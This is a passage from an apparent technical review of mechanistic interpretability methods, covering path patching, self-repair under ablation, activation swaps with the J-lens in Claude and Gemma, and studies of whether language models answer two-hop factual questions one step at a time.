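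Path patching tests a single connection, from a sender component to a receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes this method for attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. The experimenter runs the original prompt with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value, holds the other heads at their original values, and recomputes the MLPs and rescaling steps. This run gives the value the receiver would have had if only the sender had changed. The experimenter then runs the original prompt again, inserts that value at the receiver, and recomputes the later layers. Any change in the answer came from the sender's influence on the receiver, without passing through another attention head between them.

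Path patching can distinguish some arrangements that ordinary patching can't. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two cases. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or weakens its signal. Patching either component changes the output in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second. If A represents Texas and B the supposed next step, only the first case is a chain from Texas through that step to the output.

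### Why a specific wrong answer is better evidence than a broken one

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zeros, an average over many prompts, or an activation from another prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an objection from earlier work that zeros and averages push a model too far from activations that could really occur. Even when the replacement is realistic, ablation results are hard to interpret because an answer can fail for many reasons. If removing the internal state thought to represent Texas makes "Austin" unlikely, that state may have represented Texas. It may also have represented something more general, such as the fact that the question is about the United States, or its removal may have disrupted later layers that had nothing to do with U.S. states.

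A swap tests a more demanding prediction. Replacing Texas with California should make the model answer "Sacramento", and replacing it with Arizona should make the model answer "Phoenix". Very few disturbances would produce both answers by accident. The evidence is strongest when the experimenter chooses the replacement and writes down the expected answer beforehand.

In a J-lens swap, V is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for the old and new concepts, and h is the activation. Gurnee and colleagues compute

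c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, computes the amounts of the two directions that best account for h, and σ swaps those amounts. If h contains 3 units of the Texas direction and 0.5 of the California direction, h′ contains 0.5 of Texas and 3 of California. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the swap alters less unrelated information than replacing the whole vector would.

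Researchers can also use one swap to test several predictions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of France with that of China in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent, and each answer changed to match China. They tested sixteen such relations across countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. General damage to the model is a poor explanation for even 76 specific new answers.

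Failed swaps are harder to interpret, because they don't prove that the model lacks the intermediate. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, and they did particularly badly on number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the J-lens directions for number words may be a poor match for the ones it uses.

A successful swap shows that later layers use the swapped state. But as in the Dallas and Austin example, the result may be consistent with parallel clues as well as a chain of reasoning steps.

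### Components that compensate

McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. The damage was usually smaller than the removed layer's direct contribution, though they had expected it to be at least as large. In one example, after they disabled attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the original answer than usual. Around the middle of the network, such changes restored about 70% of the lost score. They call this form of self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

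Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they ablated individual attention heads on a broad sample of training text. They measured it as the actual change in the right answer's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the right answer's score rose after they ablated a head that had directly contributed to it.

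Part of this compensation comes from the rescaling step rather than from backup components. Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream vector shorter, so the rescaling step divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this amplification offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

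Some components become more important when others are missing. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". It had also identified eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. A backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ranking the heads instead by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the figure to 94%. An experimenter who removed one head at a time would probably have dismissed most of the backups.

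Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components credited with "self-repair" were active all along, rather than reacting to the damage. Suppose a head adds 1 point to the right answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, which makes it look as if something has repaired 0.7 points of the damage.

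To test this, Ahmad and colleagues didn't simply delete the signal. They varied it in steps while four models judged statements true or false. The dose λ was +1 for the original signal, 0 for a neutral midpoint and −1 for the opposite signal. If a backup switches on only after serious damage, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. For a counterweight, the contribution E should follow a straight line with a negative slope γ:

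E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. These results are good evidence for standing counterweights on that task, though Ahmad and colleagues had chosen components whose weights already connected them to words for truth and falsehood. The results don't establish that all self-repair works this way.

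Other findings are consistent with their account but don't settle the matter. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions during ordinary processing in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism can't explain its backup heads, although Ahmad and colleagues found individual counterweights in GPT-2. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the contribution of copy-suppression heads, which are known counterweights that push down a token the model is already predicting. When the experimenters removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, components other than copy-suppression heads supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair. These could be true backups or less familiar counterweights.

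Under either explanation, an ablation with little effect is weak evidence that a state was unused. Repair is usually incomplete, so ablating an important component often still has a noticeable effect. Experimenters can remove suspected backups together, compare each later component's contribution before and after the ablation, and hold the rescaling factor fixed. In the Dallas example, if we delete "Texas" at only one layer, a later layer might recover it from "Dallas". Repeating the intervention across a range of layers, as Gurnee and colleagues do with their swaps, makes this recovery less likely.

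### States the model would never produce

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods often create activations outside the range that a model produces naturally. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the circle, even though each coordinate came from a natural activation.

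This may be harmless, for example if later layers ignore the unnatural part. In the worse case, it activates a route that the model never uses on real inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units and two classes, A and B. Natural examples of A activate either the first or the second unit, natural examples of B activate neither, and the third unit is always inactive. They add the average difference between the classes to an example of B. The network then classifies the example as A, as an experimenter would hope, but only because the change has switched on the third unit, which plays no part in how the network normally recognises A.

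Grant and colleagues note that some language-model experiments make large disturbances, multiplying feature values by as much as fifteen. They added a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In one language-model experiment, a small penalty brought the activations closer to the natural range without lowering the intervention's success rate. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out an active hidden route.

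Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, show that an intervention's closeness to natural activations can be a poor guide to whether it worked through the mechanism the model normally uses. They planted hidden routes in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and made sure the routes were inactive on every test prompt. After an intervention succeeded, they could switch the routes off to see whether the success depended on them. On a task where the model chose "he" or "she", two common distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying successes that depended on a planted route, because those interventions tended to be slightly closer to natural activations than the others.

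Their alternative records the range of values that each neuron after the patch takes in natural runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the patched run with each of these neurons confined to its range and measures how much of the new answer survives. This worked well when the planted route drove individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It was often unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was abnormal.

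It is unclear how common the problem is in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task showed such signs, but only when the experimenters searched for an effective direction after excluding the genuine one. The low figures are reassuring for simple patches, although the test can miss abnormal combinations. Training an intervention to produce the desired answer is riskier, because the search can find and use a hidden route to that answer.

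### The choice of corruption and metric

Patching can give different results about where a model stores a fact, depending on how experimenters corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they added random noise to the subject's token vectors, the effect of restoring MLP activations peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared when they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Across variants of the experiment, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates inputs the model can't process normally, and they recommend replacing the subject.

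Even among natural replacements, the result depends on how much the prompts differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads twice, by the effect of restoring them and by the effect of corrupting them. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. On the task with John and Mary, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt exchanged the names but only 0.509 when it used more distant replacements, and 0.15 with those replacements in GPT-2 medium. Close pairs such as "Dallas" and "Oakland" therefore make a result easier to interpret, but it takes several pairs to show that the result isn't peculiar to one comparison.

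The choice of success measure can also change the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A measure that records only whether the top answer changed is even cruder, because it attributes the whole change to the component that pushes the answer over the threshold and none of it to those that brought the answer close.

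Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, but it can mislead in restoration experiments. The corrupted run gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely damages the model can shrink that gap and look helpful. In the earlier example, suppose a patch made the logits for "Austin" and "Sacramento" equal. The logit difference would rise from −2 to 0, giving an effect of 2/6, or 0.33, even if the patch carried no information about Texas. Looking at the two logits separately usually exposes this, because the logit for "Sacramento" will have fallen while the logit for "Austin" hasn't risen.

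## How do separate effects become evidence of a sequence?

Suppose an experimenter disturbs the Texas state inside a model and the answer "Austin" becomes less likely. Disturbing the Austin state a few layers higher has the same result. Both states affect the answer, but neither experiment tested whether the Texas state affects the Austin state, so the results don't establish a chain from "Dallas" to Texas to Austin to the answer.

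At least two arrangements other than a chain would produce the same pair of results. The model might derive Texas and Austin separately from "Dallas", with each supporting the answer independently. Or "Texas" and "Austin" might be two names for one general Texan signal, as in the parallel-clues hypothesis, so that both experiments disturbed the same thing. Repeating the experiments on more prompts wouldn't distinguish between these arrangements and a chain, because all three predict the same results.

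### Four tests of a link

Let A be the earlier state and B the later one. If A leads to B and B leads to the answer, then:

1. Changing A changes B.
2. Holding B fixed blocks A's effect on the answer.
3. Changing B leaves A alone.
4. A stops mattering at a lower layer than B does.

For the Dallas question, A is Texas and B is the Austin state, meaning the model's representation of the capital in the layers before it settles on a next word. We again measure the answer by the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento", which is 4 in the ordinary run. The layers and numbers in this example are invented.

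We start by swapping Texas for California in layers 10 to 15 and letting the later layers recompute. The logit difference falls to −2, so the model now outputs "Sacramento". If the model derives Austin from Texas, the Austin state in layers 20 to 25 should also have become a Sacramento state. The Sacramento state shouldn't already be present at layer 10, where we made the swap. If it is, the California direction probably contained some Sacramento information, and the model didn't need to look up the capital.

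Next we repeat the swap but reset the Austin state in layers 20 to 25 to its value from the ordinary run. In a pure chain, the logit difference returns to 4, because Texas affects the answer only through Austin. We can't reset the last few layers as well, because the Austin state there is the word the model is about to produce. Resetting it would block the effect of every intervention, including those unrelated to Texas.

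Suppose the difference recovers only to 3. The swap lowered it by 6 on its own and by 1 with the Austin state held fixed, so a sixth of the effect remains. Texas may affect the answer by a second route, we may have held only part of the Austin state fixed, or the swap may have done some general damage. Such damage shouldn't favour the right capital each time, so swapping in Arizona, Ohio and others helps to detect it. We can also hold more of the Austin state fixed. If the remaining effect shrinks, we had probably missed part of that state, and if it persists, a second route becomes more likely.

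Changing B and then checking A proves nothing if we check A at an earlier layer than the one we changed. Information in a forward pass never moves from later layers to earlier ones, so changing Austin at layer 20 can't affect Texas at layer 12, whatever the model is doing. We have to swap Austin for Sacramento earlier, say in layers 10 to 15, and check whether Texas is still present in the layers just after. Texas will still be there if the two steps form a chain, but it will turn into California if both readings come from one Texan signal.

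Finally, we try each swap one layer at a time. The Texas swap should work until the model has looked up the capital, say at layer 18, and do nothing after that. The Austin swap should do little in the early layers, because the model will still compute Austin later. It should then work in the layers where the Texas swap has stopped working.

| Test | Chain | One Texan signal | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
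| Swapping Texas changes the Austin state | Yes, in higher layers | Yes, immediately | No |
| Holding the Austin state fixed blocks the Texas swap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swapping Austin leaves Texas alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Texas stops mattering at a lower layer than Austin | Yes | No | Possibly |

If there is only one Texan signal, holding the Austin state fixed blocks the Texas swap by undoing it. Blocking is perhaps the most natural test of a chain, but it can't rule out parallel clues unless the experimenter also checks the depths or the effect of changing B.

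### The Dallas swap in a small open model

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) carried out the Texas swap on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers. It changed only the activation at "Dallas" after layer 21, replacing the Texas component with a California component four times as large. Before the swap, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 92%; afterwards, it gave "Sacramento" a probability of 89%. Similar swaps produced the new capital for 92% of 40 pairs of US questions and 98% of pairs about cities elsewhere in the world, while random changes never did. All the pairs were drawn from questions that the model answered correctly.

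Swapping the direction for the city itself, such as replacing Dallas with Oakland, worked less often, on 65% of the US pairs and 85% of the others. This suggests that later layers rely more on the state than on the city, as they must if the model first infers the state and then uses it to reach the answer.

Zahedi and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the activation at "Dallas" stops affecting the answer. They replaced the whole activation at that position with the one from a run about Oakland, one layer at a time. This changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Replacing the activation at the last token had no effect up to layer 24 and changed the answer from layer 25. They call this point the handoff. The experiment compares two positions rather than two concepts. A whole activation contains the city, the state and anything else the model has computed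 there, so the handoff shows the layer at which the information left "Dallas", but not whether it left as Texas or as Austin.

At the last token, J-lens readings show "Texas" at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26, which is consistent with the model fetching the state and then finding its capital. But swapping one state for another at that token gave the new capital for at most 8% of the US pairs. On the Dallas question, swapping Texas for California made the model say "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the representation of Texas at the "Dallas" token, and that the copy at the last token is readable but unused. This is plausible, though a strong swap so near the output may force the model to say "California". The failed swap at the last token is therefore weaker evidence than the successful one at "Dallas".

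A nearly perfect success rate for swaps is poor evidence that one step came before the other. In the questions about other countries, swaps worked on 98% of pairs, but the capital was readable no later than the country in 77% of the questions, as we would expect from a memorised shortcut.

### Swapping unspoken steps in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the largest set of swaps on two-step questions. The researchers used the same method as in the France and China experiment, but swapped concepts that Claude had to work out before it could answer.

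Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered "8", and the J-lens gave "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every token position changed the answer to "6". Another prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

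A third prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told Claude that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. Claude then had to repeat its last choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens gave words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging the directions for "repeat" and "switch" reversed Claude's choice in both versions. General associations seem unlikely to explain this, since "switch" favours B only if the model also takes the previous choice into account.

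Gurnee and colleagues then tested 50 two-step factual prompts, replacing the true intermediate with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful if the model's top prediction became the answer that fit the replacement. Swaps succeeded on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These swaps could succeed even if the model doesn't look up how many legs an ant has. If the spider direction overlaps with the direction for "8", and the ant direction with the one for "6", then swapping the animals also swaps the answers. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate with direct swaps of the answer over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked by carrying the answer with it, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a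 median of about 17% of the model's depth.

This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to testing order, and it is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate before it computes the answer. But it includes only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it can't show whether the model follows the same sequence on the other questions.

Gurnee and colleagues also repeated their earlier comparison of the J-space component and the remainder with the intermediates of 90 two-step prompts. They built a representation of each intermediate from averaged activations, without using the J-lens. The J-space component of each representation typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance.

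| What they swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The J-space component of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the intermediate's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row is a blocking test. As in the earlier experiment, the remainder seems to work mainly through the J-space. The surviving 6% could come from a direct route or from parts of the J-space representation that the experimenters didn't hold fixed.

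However, this experiment blocked the intermediate itself. For a question about China's capital, it links one representation of China to another, but doesn't link China to Beijing. To test the link between China and Beijing, one would swap the country while holding the representation of the capital fixed in the middle layers.

### Three stages of a sum

Arithmetic makes a sequence easier to test because each change to an intermediate value implies an exact new answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The sum inside the brackets is 21, and doubling it gives 42.

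None of these three numbers appeared in the J-lens in roughly the first third of the model. They then rose through the rankings together until around layer 71, on a scale where 100 is the final layer, when 21 reached first place. The number 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached first place only in the final layers.

To test whether these depths matter to the computation, Gurnee and colleagues used a patch that doesn't depend on the J-lens. To replace an intermediate with another value v, they computed

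h′ = h + (average activation when the intermediate is v) − (average activation when it has its true value)

at a single layer, with each average taken over many prompts. Replacing 21 changed the answer when they patched at around layer 71, but had no effect much lower or higher. Replacing 42 worked at around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

We would expect this if each state stops mattering once the model has used it. The boundaries may be less sharp than they look. The researchers sampled 25 layers, so a gap of eight points on their scale is only about two samples wide. The order is still clear, and two quite different methods give the same result.

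Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 give stronger evidence about the links between steps. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The J-lens also showed the word "doubled", and replacing that with "tripled" made the model answer 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

The two swaps with 63 are especially convincing because the model doubled 63 when it replaced 21 but not when it replaced 42. If inserting a number merely made related numbers more likely, both swaps should have had a similar effect. A reading of 126 in the layers between would confirm that the new value passed through the same stage as 42. The model could instead compute "double it and add 7" all at once, although the success of the 42 swap makes this less likely.

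Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, so the first addition in the chain seems to happen outside the J-space. Swapping the 7 made the expected new answer more likely, but still not the most likely.

### Frenchness plus capital city

Two-step facts are more open to a rival explanation than sums are. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the commissioned review mentioned earlier, sets one out in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). His example is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might recognise that champagne is French and, in parallel, that the question calls for a capital city. Adding a general "Frenchness" to "capital city" would then give Paris, without the model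 first identifying France. This is the parallel-clues hypothesis in the form of vectors:

France = Frenchness + country

Paris = Frenchness + capital city

If Japan and Tokyo have the same structure, with "Japaneseness" in place of Frenchness, then subtracting cancels the parts for "country" and "capital city":

Japan − France = Japaneseness − Frenchness = Tokyo − Paris

A J-lens swap moves the activation along the difference between two directions. On this account, swapping France for Japan therefore moves it in the same direction as swapping Paris for Tokyo. The model would output "Tokyo" either way, so a successful swap of the intermediate would not be evidence of a chain.

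The rival account predicts that the two swaps will be about equally effective at any given layer. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate was much more effective than swapping the answer, so Nanda considers it unlikely. The same result counts against the simpler idea that the directions for France and Paris merely overlap. The argument isn't conclusive, because the size of a swap depends on how much of each direction the activation contains. If the activation contained more of the France direction than the Paris direction, the France swap would be larger and might work at earlier layers even without a chain. Comparing swaps of equal size would remove this doubt.

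Nanda and two colleagues got different results when they repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B. On some of the prompts Nanda examined, swapping the intermediate worked about as well as swapping the answer. Across the two-step facts, he found that answer swaps "strictly dominate" intermediate swaps. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs, such as France and Paris, that really are related in this simple additive way.

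If he is right, the rival explanation may be true of some facts in some models, so we can't assume that a question with two steps on paper has two steps inside the model, even when a swap works. Comparing the two swaps at each depth is a better guide than the success rate.

Nanda's team also failed to reproduce the arithmetic and poetry results on Qwen, which he says could be due to their own error or the model's weaker abilities. They did reproduce the causal results on translation. He still believes that Claude stores intermediate steps in something like a working memory, partly because of the arithmetic results.

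### What the failed swaps leave open

Even in Sonnet and Opus, 30% of the swaps on two-step facts failed. A swap may fail because the model answers the question by a shortcut, but it can also fail for several other reasons.

A swap may fail because it is too weak. In the experiment that used one swap for several questions, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, while swaps between numbers worked in none of 48. When a swap failed, Claude usually kept its original answer and ranked the expected new one lower. Doubling the strength made some of the failed swaps work.

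The swap may also use the wrong direction. Zahedi and colleagues compared J-lens swaps with copying a word's whole activation from another prompt. When the task was simply to name a country's capital, the swap worked on 73% of pairs and the copy on 99%. When it was to give a word's opposite, the swap worked on none and the copy on 80%. The activation clearly carried the word, but the J-lens direction didn't capture the form the model used. Names that span several tokens cause a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues could not turn Tchaikovsky into Beethoven by swapping the J-lens directions for the names' opening fragments. When they used the template lens, which has a direction for each whole name, the swap changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German.

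In some models, the original concept may come back after a swap. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times. Each loop tends to rebuild its intermediate concepts, so an intervention has to continue through all the remaining loops. A swap confined to one loop could fail even though the model depends on the concept. The failure was simpler in Huginn, another looped model, where the swap worked on only 5 of 90 two-step prompts. On a riddle about the old currency of a boot-shaped country, "Italy" hardly appeared in Huginn's readings, and the model wrongly answered that the currency was the euro.

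One result makes it less likely that Claude took a shortcut on every question where a swap failed. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a wide range of layers, except those for words Claude was already likely to say next. Accuracy on the two-step questions dropped to nearly zero, so the questions where swaps failed must also have depended on something in the J-space. That may not have been the intermediate, because the removed directions could also have represented what the question was asking for.

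### Variables and the algorithm

Nanda distinguishes variable interpretability, which finds what a model represents (such as 21 or France), from algorithm interpretability, which finds how the model computes one variable from another. The J-lens is a tool for the first, and he expects it to reveal little about the computation beyond what we can infer by reading and changing the variables.

For the sum, the swaps show that the computation after 21 doubles the value it receives and adds 7, at least for the values tested. They don't show how the model doubles a number. It could add the number to itself, recall a memorised product, or combine a rough estimate of the size with an exact last digit. All three methods turn 21 into 42 and 63 into 126, so swapping the inputs and checking the answers can't distinguish between them.

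Gurnee and colleagues also drew an attribution graph for the arithmetic problem, a diagram of which representations contributed to which others. It included 21, "doubled", 42 and 49 in a sensible arrangement, but most of the influence on the answer came through parts of the activations that the J-lens couldn't identify. The link from "doubled" to 42 looked fairly weak in the graph, even though replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer.

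## Do models answer two-step factual questions one step at a time?

Researchers call each step of such a question a hop. Since early 2024, they have disagreed about how models answer two-hop questions, mostly in studies of smaller open models. Some think a model first works out the bridge entity and then uses it to look up the answer. Others think it recalls many related facts at once and outputs the one with the most support. The J-lens swaps on Claude, which redirected up to 70% of answers to two-hop questions, are relevant to this dispute.

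### Recalling the bridge and using it

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 45,595 two-hop prompts. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They compared this recall score with the score when the prompt named a different song, such as "Thriller". If the model doesn't work out who the singer is, the right song should give the higher score about half the time. At the best layer, the right song scored higher on 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest.

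For the second hop, they measured how closely the model's predictions matched those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the two sets of next-token probabilities and H is cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch, then

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

They then nudged the activation in the direction that most increases the recall score and checked whether consistency rose. Consistency rose on 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three models, where chance is again 50%. The larger models recalled the bridge better, but they were no better at using it.

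Both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. This is weak evidence that the two hops go together, because the tests' separate success rates were 71% and 64%, and two unrelated outcomes with those rates would coincide about 45% of the time. Results also varied a lot by type of question. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts.

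The second test records only the direction of a tiny effect, so a prompt counts as a success even if the bridge hardly influences the answer. The finding that larger models are no better at the second hop is also outdated, since newer models answer many more two-hop questions than older ones.

### Too late for the second hop

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each hop happens. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They used Patchscopes to decode activations at the subject, "Imagine", and at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became decodable.

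| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at subject, question answered correctly | Bridge at subject, question answered wrongly | Bridge at last token, answered correctly | Answer at last token, answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
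| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appeared at the subject before the answer appeared at the last token. Biran and colleagues infer that the early layers identify the bridge, such as "John Lennon", the middle layers carry that information to the last token, and later layers retrieve his wife's name. If so, a model that has learned both facts could still fail by identifying Lennon only after the layers that could have retrieved his wife's name.

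The delay is not very consistent. When the models answered wrongly, the bridge appeared later in four of the six, though by only 0.2 layers in one, and slightly earlier in the other two. The last two columns also fit a simple chain poorly, because in three models the answer became decodable at the last token before the bridge did. A chain is still possible if the model uses the bridge at the subject and its copy at the last token plays no part, as Zahedi and colleagues concluded for Gemma.

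Biran and colleagues tested their explanation with back-patching. They recorded an activation at a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer of a second run, and let the model continue. This lets the model process its partial result again with layers it has already used. They found a back-patch that produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, depending on the model and the position.

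However, they counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The models evidently had the knowledge to answer many of these questions, but we can't tell from the search how many failures were due to a late first hop.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tests timing more directly. Shi took the model's activation for an entity from a neutral sentence, "This is about" followed by the entity's name, and inserted it where a two-hop question describes that entity. This helped between layers 2 and 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and between layers 6 and 12 of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, close to the 22–34% the models reached when the question named the entity. Inserting the activation in late layers didn't help. This suggests that a model can identify the bridge entity too late to use it, but lateness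 can't be the only problem, because the models usually failed even when the question named the bridge.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, searched for the attention heads that carry the bridge to the last token in two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They selected heads that mattered more when the model had to infer the bridge than when the question supplied it. Replacing the outputs of the heads common to five languages with averages raised the loss on the right answer 39 to 89 times as much as doing the same to random heads. Amplifying these heads corrected the model's answers to up to 51.7% of the questions that it had answered correctly in English but not in another language.

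So on some questions the information needed to answer seems to be present but too weak. It is less clear that these heads carry the bridge specifically, because ranking heads by their importance on two-hop questions alone gives almost the same order as the full selection score, with a correlation of 0.96.

### Shortcuts that survive the filters

Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It might answer "United States" because her name and that country often appear together. That answer is correct, since the 1984 games were in Los Angeles, but the model could give it without working out the year. Counting such answers as two-hop reasoning overestimates how often models reason this way, and any study of their activations on these questions will mix two mechanisms.

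Biran and colleagues tried to filter out shortcuts with two shortened prompts. For the Lennon question, these were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to either one, they dropped the question. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of filter and kept only questions for which the model knew both facts. Llama 3.1 70B answered 3,538 of the remaining 10,059 English questions, or 35%.

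The filter removes questions that the model can answer from one part of the prompt, but it can't rule out parallel clues. "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse" might each add some support for Yoko Ono, so that the model fails on both shortened prompts but answers the full one without using Lennon as an intermediate step. The filter may also discard some questions that the model does answer in two steps, because a model could infer Lennon from "Imagine" without the word "performer".

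To prevent shortcuts, a dataset from late 2024 excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training text, and questions a model could answer by guessing from part of the prompt. When the best models knew the separate facts, they combined them about 80% of the time if the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year.

One possible reason for this gap is that parallel clues work unusually well for countries. A general French signal can support Paris, the euro and the French language, whereas few things are recognisably associated with the year 1984. If so, even the 80% may include answers that didn't depend on a separate country step, since excluding memorised pairs of entities doesn't exclude this kind of association.

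Researchers can rule out memorised answers more thoroughly by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, training the finished models further on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The successes are good evidence of hidden reasoning, because no training text could have contained the combined answer. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model may store facts from fine-tuning differently from those it learned in its original training.

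### How many hops newer models manage

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tests newer models on questions designed to be hard to guess, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" The model has to recall that the atomic number is 37, add it to 1900, and recall who won in 1937, without writing any steps. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and avoided obvious connections between the first fact and the answer.

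| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
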